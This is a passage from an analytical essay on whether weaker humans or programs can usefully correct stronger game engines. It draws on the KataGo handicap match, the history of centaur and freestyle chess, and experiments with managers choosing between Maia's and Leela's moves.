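A fortress is a chess position that a side far behind in material can hold indefinitely. In 2017 the Penrose Institute publicised an extreme example. White has a king and four pawns, while Black has a queen, two rooks, three bishops and several pawns. Chess programs of the time rated Black as winning easily.

The position is a draw, and an amateur who notices the colour of the bishops' squares can prove it in a few steps and so correct a program that would beat any grandmaster. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are all blocked in, so Black can move only the bishops. All three bishops move on dark squares, so they can't capture White's pawns, which stand on light ones. White can therefore move the king between light squares forever without being checked.

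Stockfish has since replaced its hand-written evaluation with a neural network, so the programs' failure in 2017 is not evidence that Stockfish 19 would fail too. Endgame tables provide a more systematic check, but only for positions with few pieces. Husna and Müller summarise an earlier comparison of Leela with such tables, which found that more training and deeper search both made Leela choose the best move more often. In some positions, though, the network proposed the right move and a short search replaced it with a wrong one. Even the strongest network with deep search failed in some endgames with only five pieces. Engines can avoid these errors by consulting the tables.

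### Shin Jinseo's match against KataGo

The people who beat KataGo with ring-shaped groups exploited a known flaw. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo over three games in Seoul without using that flaw, but with a two-stone handicap.

Shin placed two black stones before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received half a point of compensation instead of the usual 7.5. Morse puts the advantage at about 18.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Shin's win rate at the start of the last game as 99%, which assumes play at about the engine's own level. According to Morse, the Chinese program FineArt wins about 90% of its online games against professionals at the same handicap.

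KataGo won the first game on 17 July when Shin resigned after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). Shin won the second on 19 July by 4.5 points after 290 moves (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*). He won the third on 21 July by 11.5 points after 221 moves, taking the match 2–1 (서울신문, 2026, *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승*). PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls him the first person to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had already won games against it in 2023.

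The conditions favoured Shin in other ways. He had five hours per game plus overtime of 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse adds that KataGo's handicap mode was off. In that mode, the program treats its opponent as searching less than it does, and plays more aggressive moves that such an opponent may fail to answer. Morse thinks the mode could have won KataGo the second game.

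If Shin had the same 10% chance per game that professionals have against FineArt, he would win at least two of three games only about 3% of the time. He may be much better than those professionals, or the settings may have weakened KataGo considerably, but three games are too few to tell which.

Shin's wins also don't mean that he played better than KataGo over a whole game. In the second game his lead fell from about 18.5 points to 4.5, a loss of 14. In the third he lost 7 points, or about 0.06 for each of his moves. Morse says Shin gave up some of these points deliberately to simplify the position. Shin succeeded in the second game partly because he chose a long, complicated corner sequence whose correct moves he had memorised from KataGo's analysis.

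### Calculation and judgement

Morse thinks that Shin calculated better than KataGo in all three games, and that KataGo's advantage was in judgement. Shin could follow two lines to the end and see that he would be ahead in both, but could not tell which was better by a point or two. KataGo was much better at such comparisons.

The Korean and Chinese reports attribute Shin's success to avoiding fights, which seems an odd plan for the player who calculates better. Morse himself says that a person who starts a fight with a strong program has usually already lost, and Shin lost the first game after starting one in the centre. But fights also require judgement, because most lines end in positions that a player still has to evaluate. A player with an 18.5-point lead also has good reason to avoid complications, regardless of who calculates better.

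David Wu says that professionals still occasionally out-calculate the top programs in sharp positions, where the result depends on getting a precise sequence right, but that nobody beats them through better judgement over a whole game. He considers sharp tactics the programs' weakest point, though he thinks the programs are still better at them than people on average. Morse's claim about three games goes further than Wu's, and it rests on one expert's impression of a weakened opponent.

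*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) compares errors in 200 games by professionals since 2016 with errors in 200 games between engines, using KataGo to evaluate each position with 1,000 visits. An error is a loss of three points or more. The comparison leaves out positions where either side's win rate is below 10%, because engines often play hopeless invasions once they are losing, as AlphaGo seemed to do after move 87. This makes the comparison fairer, but it still relies on KataGo's evaluations. Shin has said in commentaries on his own games that some of KataGo's recommendations are errors, and a study of this kind could not settle whether he is right.

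### Who is right in a single position

A player's rating reflects average results over the positions that usually arise, so we can't use it to determine who is right about a particular one. In the clearest cases here, the weaker judge could give a short argument with a definite answer, such as that the ring has no escape or that the bishops can never reach a light square. There is no comparable evidence that people are better than the programs at judging which of two quiet moves gives slightly better prospects.

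Suppose, with invented numbers, that a learner tends to misjudge 10 positions in every 1,000. It finds the correct move in 20% of these, while its corrector does so in 90%. In the other 990, the learner is right 97% of the time and the corrector 70%. Accepting corrections only in those 10 positions gains about 7 correct moves, while accepting them everywhere loses about 260 overall. The weaker corrector is therefore useful to a learner that can recognise those 10 positions.

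Such positions rarely occur unless someone looks for them, so they give little reason to doubt the machines' judgment in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues trained a program to find them, and the chess fortress and the endgame puzzles are compositions. Of the cases above, move 78 is the clearest example of an error in a serious game where both players were simply trying to win. KataGo's misjudgment of rings doesn't make a professional's dislike of one of its quiet opening moves more credible.

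But a program with a flaw that ordinary opponents rarely expose is still vulnerable to an opponent who knows about it. Pelrine, who knew what to aim for, won 14 games out of 15. If a flaw makes a program lose one extra game in a thousand against equal opponents, its rating falls by less than one Elo point. The strong network's rating in Husna and Müller's study had a margin of error of 14 points, too large to reveal such a flaw.

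Players may also miss these errors because they trust the program too much. The Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报) notes that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, its opponents usually assume it has an answer ready. They are usually right, but a player who assumed the same about KataGo's rings would not have attacked them.

Morse thinks hunting for such flaws is pointless because developers can train the program on whatever anyone finds. The nine rounds of retraining suggest that this is harder than it sounds. He makes a better point about the limits of human correction: the ring-shaped groups became famous because people can easily understand them, but KataGo's other blind spots may not be as easy to understand.

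## Tournaments of human and engine teams

The people who beat KataGo were its opponents, so they exploited its mistakes instead of correcting them. In centaur chess, a person consults engines during the game but chooses each move, and so can stop an engine's mistake before it reaches the board. Here the engine is the learner and the person is the corrector. Grandmasters first tried this in 1998, when the best of them could still compete with engines, and others continued long after engines had surpassed them. The results should help show when human help stopped being useful, but most give only a team's score and not who chose which move.

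### What a centaur player does

In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel (2014) lists what a person can contribute. The player decides how long to spend on a move, which variations deserve deeper analysis, and whether the engine should examine one line or several. The player also compares engines, chooses between moves that the engines rate equally, and applies general knowledge about the type of position. Before the game, the player prepares an opening book, a file of moves that the engine can play without calculating.

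Only part of the human's work in these teams is correcting the engine. Overriding the engine means playing a move it rates lower, which helps only if the player understands something about the position that the engine has missed. Players also manage the engines by deciding which positions to analyse and for how long. The engines' evaluations can still settle the choice of move, so someone can manage them well without being good at chess.

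A game from the 2014 tournament shows the difference. Erdogan Günes, with Black, could have won with a queen check, but several engines rated the check as a draw or close to one, because the winning line includes a rook sacrifice whose benefit appears only about ten moves later. Günes trusted the engines and played a rook move that led to a level ending. When Nickel tested the position on a four-core computer, Stockfish took three minutes to find the check and Houdini, another leading engine, took 80. But after Nickel entered the check and the obvious moves that follow it by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes could therefore have found the win by directing the engines to the right line, without overruling them.

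Engines that play unattended also depend on human work, since somebody chooses the program, adjusts its settings and prepares its opening book. So when teams of humans and engines play against them, the results measure only what people add during the game.

### From León to the PAL/CSS tournaments

After his loss to Deep Blue, Kasparov proposed matches in which each player uses an engine, and called this advanced chess. In the first match, in León in June 1998, he and Veselin Topalov both used the engine Fritz 5 and drew 3–3. Viswanathan Anand won the León events of 1999, 2000 and 2001, and lost to Kramnik in 2002. Both sides had a grandmaster and an engine, so these matches can't show whether a grandmaster with an engine plays better than the engine alone.

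The PAL/CSS tournaments, eight online events between 2005 and 2008, provide a better test. In these freestyle tournaments, a team could use any help, including other people, and an engine could play alone.

The first freestyle tournament, in June 2005, produced centaur chess's best-known result. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs with American ratings of 1685 and 1398, won the final 2½–1½ against the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a teammate rated above 2600. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), the amateurs ran four engines on three computers. The special-purpose machine Hydra, with up to 32 processors, had already been eliminated. Some observers suspected that a top grandmaster, perhaps Kasparov, had secretly helped the amateurs. Kasparov denied it and noted that the rules would have allowed such help.

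A four-game final proves little, because two equal teams that draw 60% of their games will still produce a winner in about seven out of ten such matches. The pair's later record is more informative. By mid-2007 their team had scored 57.7% over 65 games. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) includes a rating list that places them 33rd among the 118 teams and players with at least 15 games. They ranked above the grandmasters Tony Kosten and Petr Hába, so two weak players could compete at this level, but they were not the best at it.

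The sixth tournament, in June 2007, gives the clearest comparison between centaurs and engines from this period. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reports that about half of the 112 entrants in the qualifying stage let an engine play automatically. One of these entries, Mission Control, won with 6½ out of 8. It was a copy of the engine Rybka running on 32 processors. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engine entries, about the same share as in the whole field, and none of the grandmasters qualified.

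In the final, Mission Control came sixth with 4 points out of 9. In the first round, the team Flyingfatman led it into a sharp opening and played a fairly new move that was not in Mission Control's opening book. Mission Control kept playing quickly when it should have taken more time. Three moves later, after briefly trying out lines with an engine, Flyingfatman played a bishop move that prepared a sacrifice six moves further on. Mission Control, which could search about 21 plies ahead, detected the sacrifice only two or three moves later and then resigned. Flyingfatman won mostly through good management, using an engine to look beyond the other engine's horizon.

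Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's author, won the final with 6 points, and three other teams scored 5½. Luck may explain much of these results. The ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, while ten equally strong teams with the same share of draws (62%) would produce about 1.0. Nickel later wrote that centaurs did better than engines in the PAL/CSS events, especially in round-robin tournaments, where they could prepare for opponents they knew in advance. Mission Control's two results fit this explanation but don't prove it.

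Rajlich had also won the third tournament. The other winners were a team built around Hydra; the Czechs Jiri Dufek and Roman Chytilek; Dagh Nielsen of Denmark; Eros Riccio of Italy; and a team whose captain, according to ChessBase's *Chess Festival in Benidorm*, was Anson Williams. Williams led the winning team again in 2014.

### Kasparov's explanation

In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a February 2010 essay that The Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010) excerpts, Kasparov wrote that he thought the amateurs won in 2005 because they were so good at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. In a passage that Los Thunderlads' *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess* reproduces, he concludes that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong player with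 a machine and an inferior process.

The amateurs' results over 65 games and the failure of every grandmaster to qualify in June 2007 support the first part of the claim, that chess strength mattered little. There is less evidence for the second part, that the process made the difference. A team's score also depends on its hardware, opening book and luck, and Kasparov's essay relies on a single tournament. The Günes game does show that a good process could find moves the engines would otherwise have missed.

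Kasparov's claim also gives little support to the idea that humans helped by correcting the engines' chess moves. If two amateurs could match grandmasters, then knowing more chess than one's rivals brought little advantage, and the better process was largely a matter of using the engines more effectively.

### Regan's comparison of moves

Kenneth Regan, whose work with Haworth supplied the error rates for chess masters given earlier, compared the moves of freestyle entrants and engines in the University at Buffalo's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He used Stockfish 4, released in August 2013, to judge 850 freestyle performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments, each with at least 100 moves. He compared them with 849 performances by engines in the same years, half from computer championships and half from matches organised by the rating group CEGT. Because the two groups were almost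 equal in size, freestyle entrants should take about half of the top places if both groups played equally well.

When Regan ranked the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's first choice, the human and engine teams took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. They took slightly less than half of the top places in the rankings by average error, where the engines did well because of the CEGT matches.

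One reason for caution is that the CEGT engines had more time. They had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had 60 or 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. This may explain why the engines did so well on average error.

Treating the 850 performances as the work of centaurs has a more serious problem. The data include every PAL/CSS tournament in full, and about half the entrants in the qualifying stage of the sixth let an engine play automatically. Some of the best freestyle performances may therefore have come from engines with a good opening book and fast hardware.

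The choice of referee also matters, because many freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka and would naturally have agreed with Rybka 3, the referee in Regan's earlier version of the study. Stockfish 4 reduces this problem, since only its ancestor Glaurung existed at the time of the tournaments. Even so, a high matching score doesn't guarantee good play, because it counts every departure from the engine's first choice equally, while a few large mistakes can dominate the average error. Entrants who usually followed strong engines but sometimes overrode them badly would do well on matching and worse on average error. Longer thinking time for the CEGT engines could produce the same pattern, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

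### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, followed the same people through three kinds of tournament. In conventional tournaments they played without help, in centaur tournaments they could consult an engine, and in engine tournaments they only chose and tuned the program. The 112 players had an average Elo rating slightly above 1800, and their engines averaged 3155.

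The researchers used a multinomial logistic model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a win or a loss relative to a draw. A positive coefficient means the outcome becomes more likely as the player's own rating rises.

| | Conventional | Centaur | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of one Elo point on winning | +0.0048 | +0.0001 (p = 0.80) | −0.0208 (p = 0.60) |
| Effect of one Elo point on losing | −0.0040 | −0.0009 (p = 0.04) | −0.0273 (p = 0.78) |
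| Games in the model | 4,929 | 905 | 122 |
| Share of draws | 39% | 54% | 77% |

In conventional games, an extra 100 rating points multiplied the odds of winning instead of drawing by about 1.6. In centaur games, they multiplied those odds by only about 1.01 and reduced the odds of losing by about 9%. The estimates for engine tournaments are too uncertain to be useful. The engines' ratings had no detectable effect either, perhaps because everyone could get a similarly strong program.

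Some people were consistently better at centaur chess than others. Krakowski and colleagues measured this skill from each player's earlier results in centaur tournaments, much as an Elo rating does. Players who scored one standard deviation higher on this measure were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win a centaur game. The researchers found background information on 12 of the 20 tournament winners. Ten of these had studied computer science, data science or software engineering, and only six had official chess ratings, which averaged 1994.

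The study is best known for finding that skill in the mixed setting is unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. For centaur tournaments, the coefficient linking the two was −0.033, with a p-value of 0.34. For engine tournaments it was −0.060, with a p-value of 0.06, from only 84 observations. But this model gives each player a separate baseline, so it measures whether players' skill as centaurs changed as their own ratings changed. It does not directly compare grandmasters with amateurs, and most adults' ratings change slowly. The vanishing effect of ratings on centaur results is stronger evidence that chess skill mattered little.

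The study's measure of human skill could also include the effect of good equipment. The results held after controlling for the engine's rating, but the researchers had no measure of the team's hardware. Selection is another possible problem, because strong players increasingly avoided centaur chess. In 2005 the average rating was 2462 in centaur tournaments and 2487 in conventional ones, and the ratings diverged later. The findings on chess skill still held when the analysis was limited to 2005 to 2008.

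An engine rated 3155 is far stronger than either an 1800 or a 2500 player. If both players mostly accepted its moves, their own ratings would hardly affect the results. The same would be true if both often overrode it with about equally bad moves, so the study can't show whether the overrides helped.

### A grandmaster's overrides, move by move

In *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky describes four games he played in July 2014 against Stockfish 5, rated about 3290, with the help of Rybka 3, rated about 3050. Stockfish had no opening book. The team drew one game and lost three, scoring half a point. By the Elo formula, Rybka alone would be expected to score about 0.8 points, so there is no sign that Naroditsky made up any of the difference between the engines, though four games are too few to rule out a modest contribution.

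Naroditsky's notes say where he followed Rybka and where he didn't. The verdicts in the table are his own.

| Game and move | What he did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1, move 15 | Followed Rybka's first choice without question | Lost a pawn and, in effect, the game |
| Game 1, move 28 | Rejected the pawn capture Rybka recommended | Gave up his remaining counterplay in a bad position |
| Game 2, move 16 | Rejected Rybka's choice of pawn capture | Avoided serious difficulties |
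| Game 2, move 56 | Quickly played a move that Rybka briefly preferred | Turned a probable draw into a loss |
| Game 3, move 15 | Rejected an exchange of knights | Gave Stockfish the initiative |
| Game 4, opening | Chose a defence that Rybka disliked | Reached a blocked position and drew |

Two of the four overrides did harm. The two that helped were in game 2, where he was avoiding tactical complications, and game 4, where he was aiming for a blocked position, a type that engines of the time often misjudged. Stockfish let him close the position completely and still rated itself clearly ahead, although neither side could make progress. His knowledge of a general weakness in engines was more useful than his opinion of particular moves, much as Pelrine's knowledge of the ring-shaped groups was in Go.

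The worst move in game 2, a pawn move, came from poor management. Naroditsky was tired and did not give Rybka time to check it. He wrote that he would never have played it if he had thought about the position himself. Accepting an engine's move after a few seconds can combine the weaknesses of both partners, because neither has examined it properly.

### When the human contribution faded

Accounts of centaur chess sometimes give a single date after which human help no longer improved an engine's play. In November 2013, Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big ...* cited the economist Tyler Cowen and Regan in reporting that engines were overtaking centaurs, the teams of humans and engines, or soon would. It gave no match result to support this, and the result of the next large tournament suggested the opposite.

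That was the Freestyle Battle of 2014, in which 30 entrants all played each other and could choose before each round whether to play as a centaur or let an engine play. After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs led engines by 53½ to 42½, with 24 wins, 59 draws and 13 losses. But the centaurs had played White more often, and they scored about 65% with White and 44% with Black. Giving both colours equal weight makes their score 54.4%, an advantage of about 30 Elo points. Two equally strong sides would produce a gap at least this large in 96 games about one time in eight.

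The centaurs' lead also depended on which engines they played. They broke even against a private engine on powerful hardware, with 4 wins, 22 draws and 4 losses, and scored 58% against the rest. Nickel attributes much of their lead to the opening, since 20 of the 24 wins came with White, and the lead almost vanished when they gained no advantage from the opening.

*Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (The Week in Chess, 2014) reports that Williams's team won the tournament by a point. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* (Ang, 2014) describes it as a team of four that included a former freestyle champion and an opening-book specialist. Alcala, the runner-up, played alone.

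By 2017, centaurs (teams of a human and an engine) no longer had an average advantage over engines alone during play. A pure engine called Zor won that year's Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by a participant called Ozymandias, lists everyone's performance ratings after about 20 rounds. Seventeen entrants had played at least 15 games as centaurs, and 49 had played at least 15 with an engine alone. The average rating in both groups was about 2492, and the two averages differed by less than one point.

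These ratings don't rule out a small human contribution. With 89% of games drawn, distinguishing a 7-point Elo advantage from luck would take about 1,100 games between centaurs and engines, and the whole tournament had only 781 games. Ozymandias thought centaurs were still slightly better but the difference was negligible. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a discussion thread started by Ozymandias, another participant, Thomas Zipproth, wrote that most wins came from errors in opening books or from games against a small group of weak entrants.

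Zipproth's own entry relied on a large opening book that he extended by having an engine analyse lost games and critical lines. He found that this method could solve almost every difficult opening position. Opening preparation had been the centaurs' main source of wins in 2014, and an engine could now use such preparation without human help during the game.

The centaurs' advantage therefore shrank gradually, at least at these time limits. They were probably somewhat better than engines up to 2008, still had a small and uncertain lead in 2014, and were level in 2017. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic if engines improved faster than the people correcting them, though better opening books and more frequent draws also contributed.

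### Adding nothing and doing harm

A person who always plays the engine's move adds nothing, but does little harm beyond the time spent entering moves. The harm comes from bad overrides, poor use of time and accidents. Equal average results in 2017 could mean that most centaur players rarely overrode their engines, or that some improved their engines' results and others made them worse.

The ratings give some support to the second possibility. Centaurs made up 17 of the 66 regular entrants, but they took four of the top ten places and three of the bottom five. These numbers are small, and weak hardware may explain some of the poor results. Still, one player in the thread, who posts as jefk, described a method that could plausibly help. At critical moments he compared several engines and, when he sensed that an attack was possible, picked an aggressive move from their suggestions rather than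 one of his own.

Players lost some freestyle games by accident. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* lists games in which a player entered the wrong move. In one, Black moved a rook to the wrong square instead of making a capture, which let White keep the queen and win. The list also includes a game in which a player short of time resigned in an only slightly worse position because he wrongly thought he had blundered. Another entry is an engine bug, so playing without a person was not completely safe either.

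Ozymandias left out disconnections and changed the results of some games that contained blunders before calculating the 2017 ratings, to estimate how well the entrants really played. According to Zipproth, draws had become so common that mouse slips and lost connections would otherwise dominate the results. The adjustments are reasonable for comparing the quality of analysis, but they leave out some of the ways a person can hurt a team's results.

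Tournament records show the moves and often the time each one took, but not what the engines recommended. To find out which overrides helped, organisers would have to save the engines' recommendations before every move and use a much stronger engine to compare them with the move played. Naroditsky's notes make a similar comparison for a few moves, but they rely on the memory of the person who chose them.

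### Correspondence chess

Players in correspondence chess have days for each move and may use engines. They can run several programs overnight, follow a line by hand for thirty moves and return to it the next day. These conditions give people the best chance to improve on an engine's first suggestion, so if human help still decided games anywhere, it should do so in correspondence chess.

The final of the 33rd World Correspondence Championship ran from November 2022 to August 2025 with 17 players. Tani's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (2025) records that 126 of its 136 games were drawn. The other ten were wins against the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, who died during the tournament, so nobody won a game by outplaying an opponent. Ten people shared the title.

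The players may still have added something despite this result. Chess is probably a draw with good play, so two teams could both find better moves than their engines would have found alone and still draw every game. No engine took part alone, and one that did might have lost a game or two. But no finalist had enough additional understanding to beat another finalist even once in almost three years.

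The organisers had trouble finding players for the next final, which began in December 2024 with 15 people instead of 17. A different scoring system might make small differences between players visible again. A reader describes one in the comments on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* (2025). In a draw, the side with more material at the end gets 3 points and the other gets 1, or each gets 2 if material is equal. Grandmaster Karsten Müller expects this system to produce fewer level results than top correspondence chess does now. A player could then gain from a correction that wins a pawn, even if the pawn isn't enough to win the game.

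## Experiments that choose between a weaker and a stronger player

When both members of a team are programs, researchers can record the move each one selects in every position, which tournament records leave out, and try different ways of choosing between those moves. In *Modeling the Centaur*, David Shoresh and Yonatan Loewenstein did this with one program that imitates people and another that taught itself.

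### A team of two programs and a manager

The imitator is Maia, a neural network trained only on games between people to predict the move a person would play. Shoresh and Loewenstein used a version with a rating of about 1900 and paired it with Leela, which is self-taught. Each program proposed the move its network ranked highest, without searching ahead.

When Maia and Leela proposed the same move, the team played it. When they differed, a manager chose between the two moves and couldn't propose a third. The manager is a filter in the sense used earlier. The researchers compared four managers.

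The random manager picked one of the two moves by coin toss. The expert manager, the chess engine Stockfish 14, evaluated both moves and picked the one with the higher value.

The third manager was a network that the researchers trained on game results. It was given the position but not the two proposed moves, so it could learn only which player to trust in which kind of position. An earlier draft of *Modeling the Centaur* explains that a manager given the moves might learn to play chess itself. In each round of training, the team played games that started from a collection of over 28,000 openings. Whenever Maia and Leela proposed different moves, the researchers played the game out from each move, with the current manager making the later choices. They then trained the next manager on the results.

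The last manager was an oracle with access to the opponent. It played the game to the end after each of the two moves, using the opponent's actual replies, and chose the move that led to the better result. To save computing time, it let the stronger of Maia and Leela make all the team's later moves in these simulations, instead of examining every later choice between them as a perfect oracle would.

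For the main test, the researchers picked a Leela network slightly weaker than Maia. The opponent was Stockfish 11, searching one ply ahead. Each team played both sides of 500 openings that the trained manager had not seen, for 1,000 games in all. The last column of the table converts the scores with the Elo formula.

| Who chose the moves | Average score per game | Elo points above Maia alone |
|---|---|---|
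| Leela alone | 0.3515 | −36 |
| Maia alone | 0.3995 | 0 |
| Team with expert manager, searching one ply | 0.4775 | +55 |
| Team with expert manager, best result with deeper search | 0.501 | +71 |
| Team with trained manager | 0.5435 | +101 |
| Team with oracle | 0.799 | +311 |

The random manager scored between Maia and Leela. Switching at random might have disrupted both players' plans, or the variety might have helped, but neither effect was large enough to move the team's score outside that range.

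The expert and the trained manager both achieved synergy, since their teams beat Maia alone. The researchers conclude that knowing the two players matters more than knowing chess. But the difference between the two managers is less certain than it looks in the table. The reported test statistic of 2.95 fits a comparison with the one-ply expert's score of 0.4775. The same calculation with the best expert's score of 0.501 gives about 1.9, just below the usual threshold for significance. Draws make scores less variable than this calculation assumes, so the trained manager probably was better, but another thousand games would help to check this.

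### Why a stronger expert hardly helped

If Stockfish 14 had played the games itself, searching 15 plies ahead, it would have scored 0.942, about 555 Elo points above Maia. With Stockfish as manager, the team scored no higher than 0.501 at any search depth.

One reason is that an engine evaluates a move as if it will also play the moves that follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team can sacrifice a piece or make a quiet move. Stockfish would go on to score 90% after the sacrifice and 70% after the quiet move, so it picks the sacrifice. But the sacrifice must be followed by several exact moves, and Maia and Leela would score only 45% after it, compared with 60% after the quiet move. Stockfish's choice would be best if it played on alone, but it lowers the team's score. A deeper search can make this worse by finding more wins that the team can't carry out.

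Shoresh and Loewenstein call this the curse of knowledge, the difficulty experts have in allowing for what others don't know. They offer it as the probable explanation but did not test it directly. A simple test would be to have the expert evaluate each move by letting Maia and Leela continue the game. The trained manager learned from games that Maia and Leela did continue, which may be why it did better.

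The expert could also choose only between two moves, and when both are poor, even perfect judgement gains little. The trained manager did better with the same choices, which suggests that this limit was not the whole problem.

People can also have trouble continuing after a strong move that someone else has found. INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes an experiment with about 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, a program revealed the best move at critical moments. In others it only warned that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help. When players were told the best move, they played better at that moment but made more mistakes and took longer over the moves that followed. A warning alone helped them less at that moment, but they also played better afterwards. For the experts, the warning gave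 over 70% of the benefit of being told the move.

The researchers attribute the later mistakes to players thinking less when the program told them what to do. One participant admitted to becoming lazy and trusting the moves without calculating. This differs from the curse of knowledge, where the position is too hard for the team, though both could happen in the same game. In both cases, judging a correction only by the value of the proposed move can overstate how much the learner gains.

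### What the trained manager learned

The manager was trained without the rules of chess, but it learned something about the game. Its network gave more weight to pieces than to empty squares, and more to pieces under attack than to other pieces. The researchers found no sign that it had learned to predict Maia's or Leela's moves. It seems to have used the position alone to estimate which player was more likely to be right.

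They then looked for a rule that a person could use. They compared positions where the manager chose Maia with those where it chose Leela, on features such as material, the number of legal moves and the freedom of the king. Every difference was small, and the clearest were in the opponent's position. When the manager chose Maia, the opponent had on average 26.7 legal moves and 22.7 points of material (by the traditional count of 1 for a pawn up to 9 for a queen), compared with 32.5 moves and 27.7 points when it chose Leela. The team's own material was almost the same in both cases, so the manager chose Maia more often when the team was well ahead.

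When the researchers trained a manager that could only add up weighted values of these features, it chose the same player every time. A deep network that combined the same features in more complex ways scored 0.47, clearly above Maia alone but below the full manager. In 1982, Danny Kopec and Ivan Bratko had found that machines were better at tactics and people at positional play, particularly with pawn structures. The manager experiments found no such simple difference between Maia and Leela. This is discouraging for a learner who wants a rule of thumb for accepting corrections, although the experiments used eight kinds of feature that the researchers chose themselves, and others might work better.

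### What the oracle's score can prove

The oracle doubled Maia's score without adding any moves of its own. Shoresh and Loewenstein take this as evidence of great potential for synergy. They also point out that no manager could use the oracle's method in a real game, because it requires knowing how the opponent will reply.

That access can raise the score a lot by itself. Suppose the team's two moves are always equally good, and each leads to a win in 40% of games, depending on whether this opponent blunders later. A manager who can see how both games end wins whenever at least one of them is a win, which happens in 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of cases. If the team disagrees a second time, the manager gets another chance to find a win, and the total rises to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. This is close to the oracle's score, although neither player's judgement was better than the other's. Real games are less favourable,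 because the outcomes of similar moves are related and a player who is already losing has fewer chances, but they also contain many more than two disagreements.

The oracle therefore reached 0.799 partly by choosing better moves and partly by choosing moves that led this particular opponent into mistakes. Only the first kind of choice is evidence about whether a weaker player's corrections are worth having. To separate the two, the researchers could have a much stronger engine evaluate the oracle's choices, or play out the same disagreements against a different opponent. They could also have the oracle choose between a single player's first and second choices of move. If the score rose nearly as much, most of the gain would come from foresight and not from the difference between Maia and Leela.

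What a fair manager could achieve remains unknown. It is at least 0.5435, since the trained manager reached that without seeing the future.

### When one player is much stronger

The evenly matched team is a poor model of a learner that has surpassed its corrector. Shoresh and Loewenstein therefore kept Maia the same and replaced Leela with three successively stronger networks. They also strengthened the opponent, setting Stockfish 14 to search 4, 7 and then 10 plies, so that Leela alone always scored about 0.5. The expert manager was Stockfish 14 at 15 plies. In these teams, Leela represents the learner and Maia the corrector, and a team shows synergy only if it scores higher than Leela alone.

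| Leela's strength | Expert manager | Trained manager | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step above Maia | Synergy, larger than the trained manager's | Synergy (test statistic 2.18) | Large synergy |
| Second step | No synergy | No synergy | Considerable synergy |
| Third step | No synergy | No synergy | Considerable synergy |

The trained manager's gain at the first step was small, at most about 0.05 given a test statistic of 2.18 and 1,000 games per team. The two managers also ranked in the opposite order from the even team, so knowing the players does not always matter more than knowing chess. At the larger gaps, neither manager could improve on playing Leela's move every time.

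The oracle, by contrast, still gained, even though it rarely chose Maia's move. The researchers infer that the weaker player has the right move in a small number of important positions. Maia's moves may have been chosen rarely in part because the oracle's simulations continue with the stronger player, which is better at following up its own ideas. Because the oracle had access to the opponent, some of these positions may also have been important only against that version of Stockfish.

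If the inference is right, it would explain why the other managers failed. Suppose Maia's move is better in 2 of every 100 disagreements. A manager that always picks Leela's move is right 98 times, and its training contains few exceptions. By the filter condition, with equal stakes, a manager would have to accept good corrections at 49 times the rate of bad ones to match Leela alone. Unequal stakes could lower that ratio, but the manager would still have to identify the two good corrections.

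The experiment also leaves out much of what people did in centaur chess. Maia matches human moves a little over half the time, and when it disagreed with Leela it favored captures, checks and castling, as people tend to. However, it did not avoid moving pieces backwards any more than Leela did, although people are known to avoid such moves. More importantly, Maia never spends longer on a difficult position, checks a line with an engine or revises its choice. Leela without search is also much weaker than Leela at full strength. Search would correct many of its tactical oversights, including some that Maia could have caught, so the simulation may overstate how useful a player of Maia's level would be to a modern engine.

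The two players also couldn't explain their moves to the manager. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) proposes a way to explain such moves. Given two candidate moves, the method looks for ideas that become true after one but not the other, and states them in words. A manager might learn from these that a correction was based on a threat the learner had missed. But the method is judged by how well its ideas separate favourable positions from unfavourable ones, and a plausible idea may not be the reason the engine preferred the move.

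### Training the stronger player to expect a weaker partner

A manager protects the team from a weak player by refusing its moves, but the stronger player in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) can't refuse them and has to prepare for them instead.

Their weaker player was a version of Maia that imitates people rated 1100 on Lichess, who are stronger than only about a fifth of the site's players. The stronger player to beat was a small version of Leela, this time with search. They estimated its rating at about 3050. Each team paired one strong program with one Maia, and the teams played in two formats.

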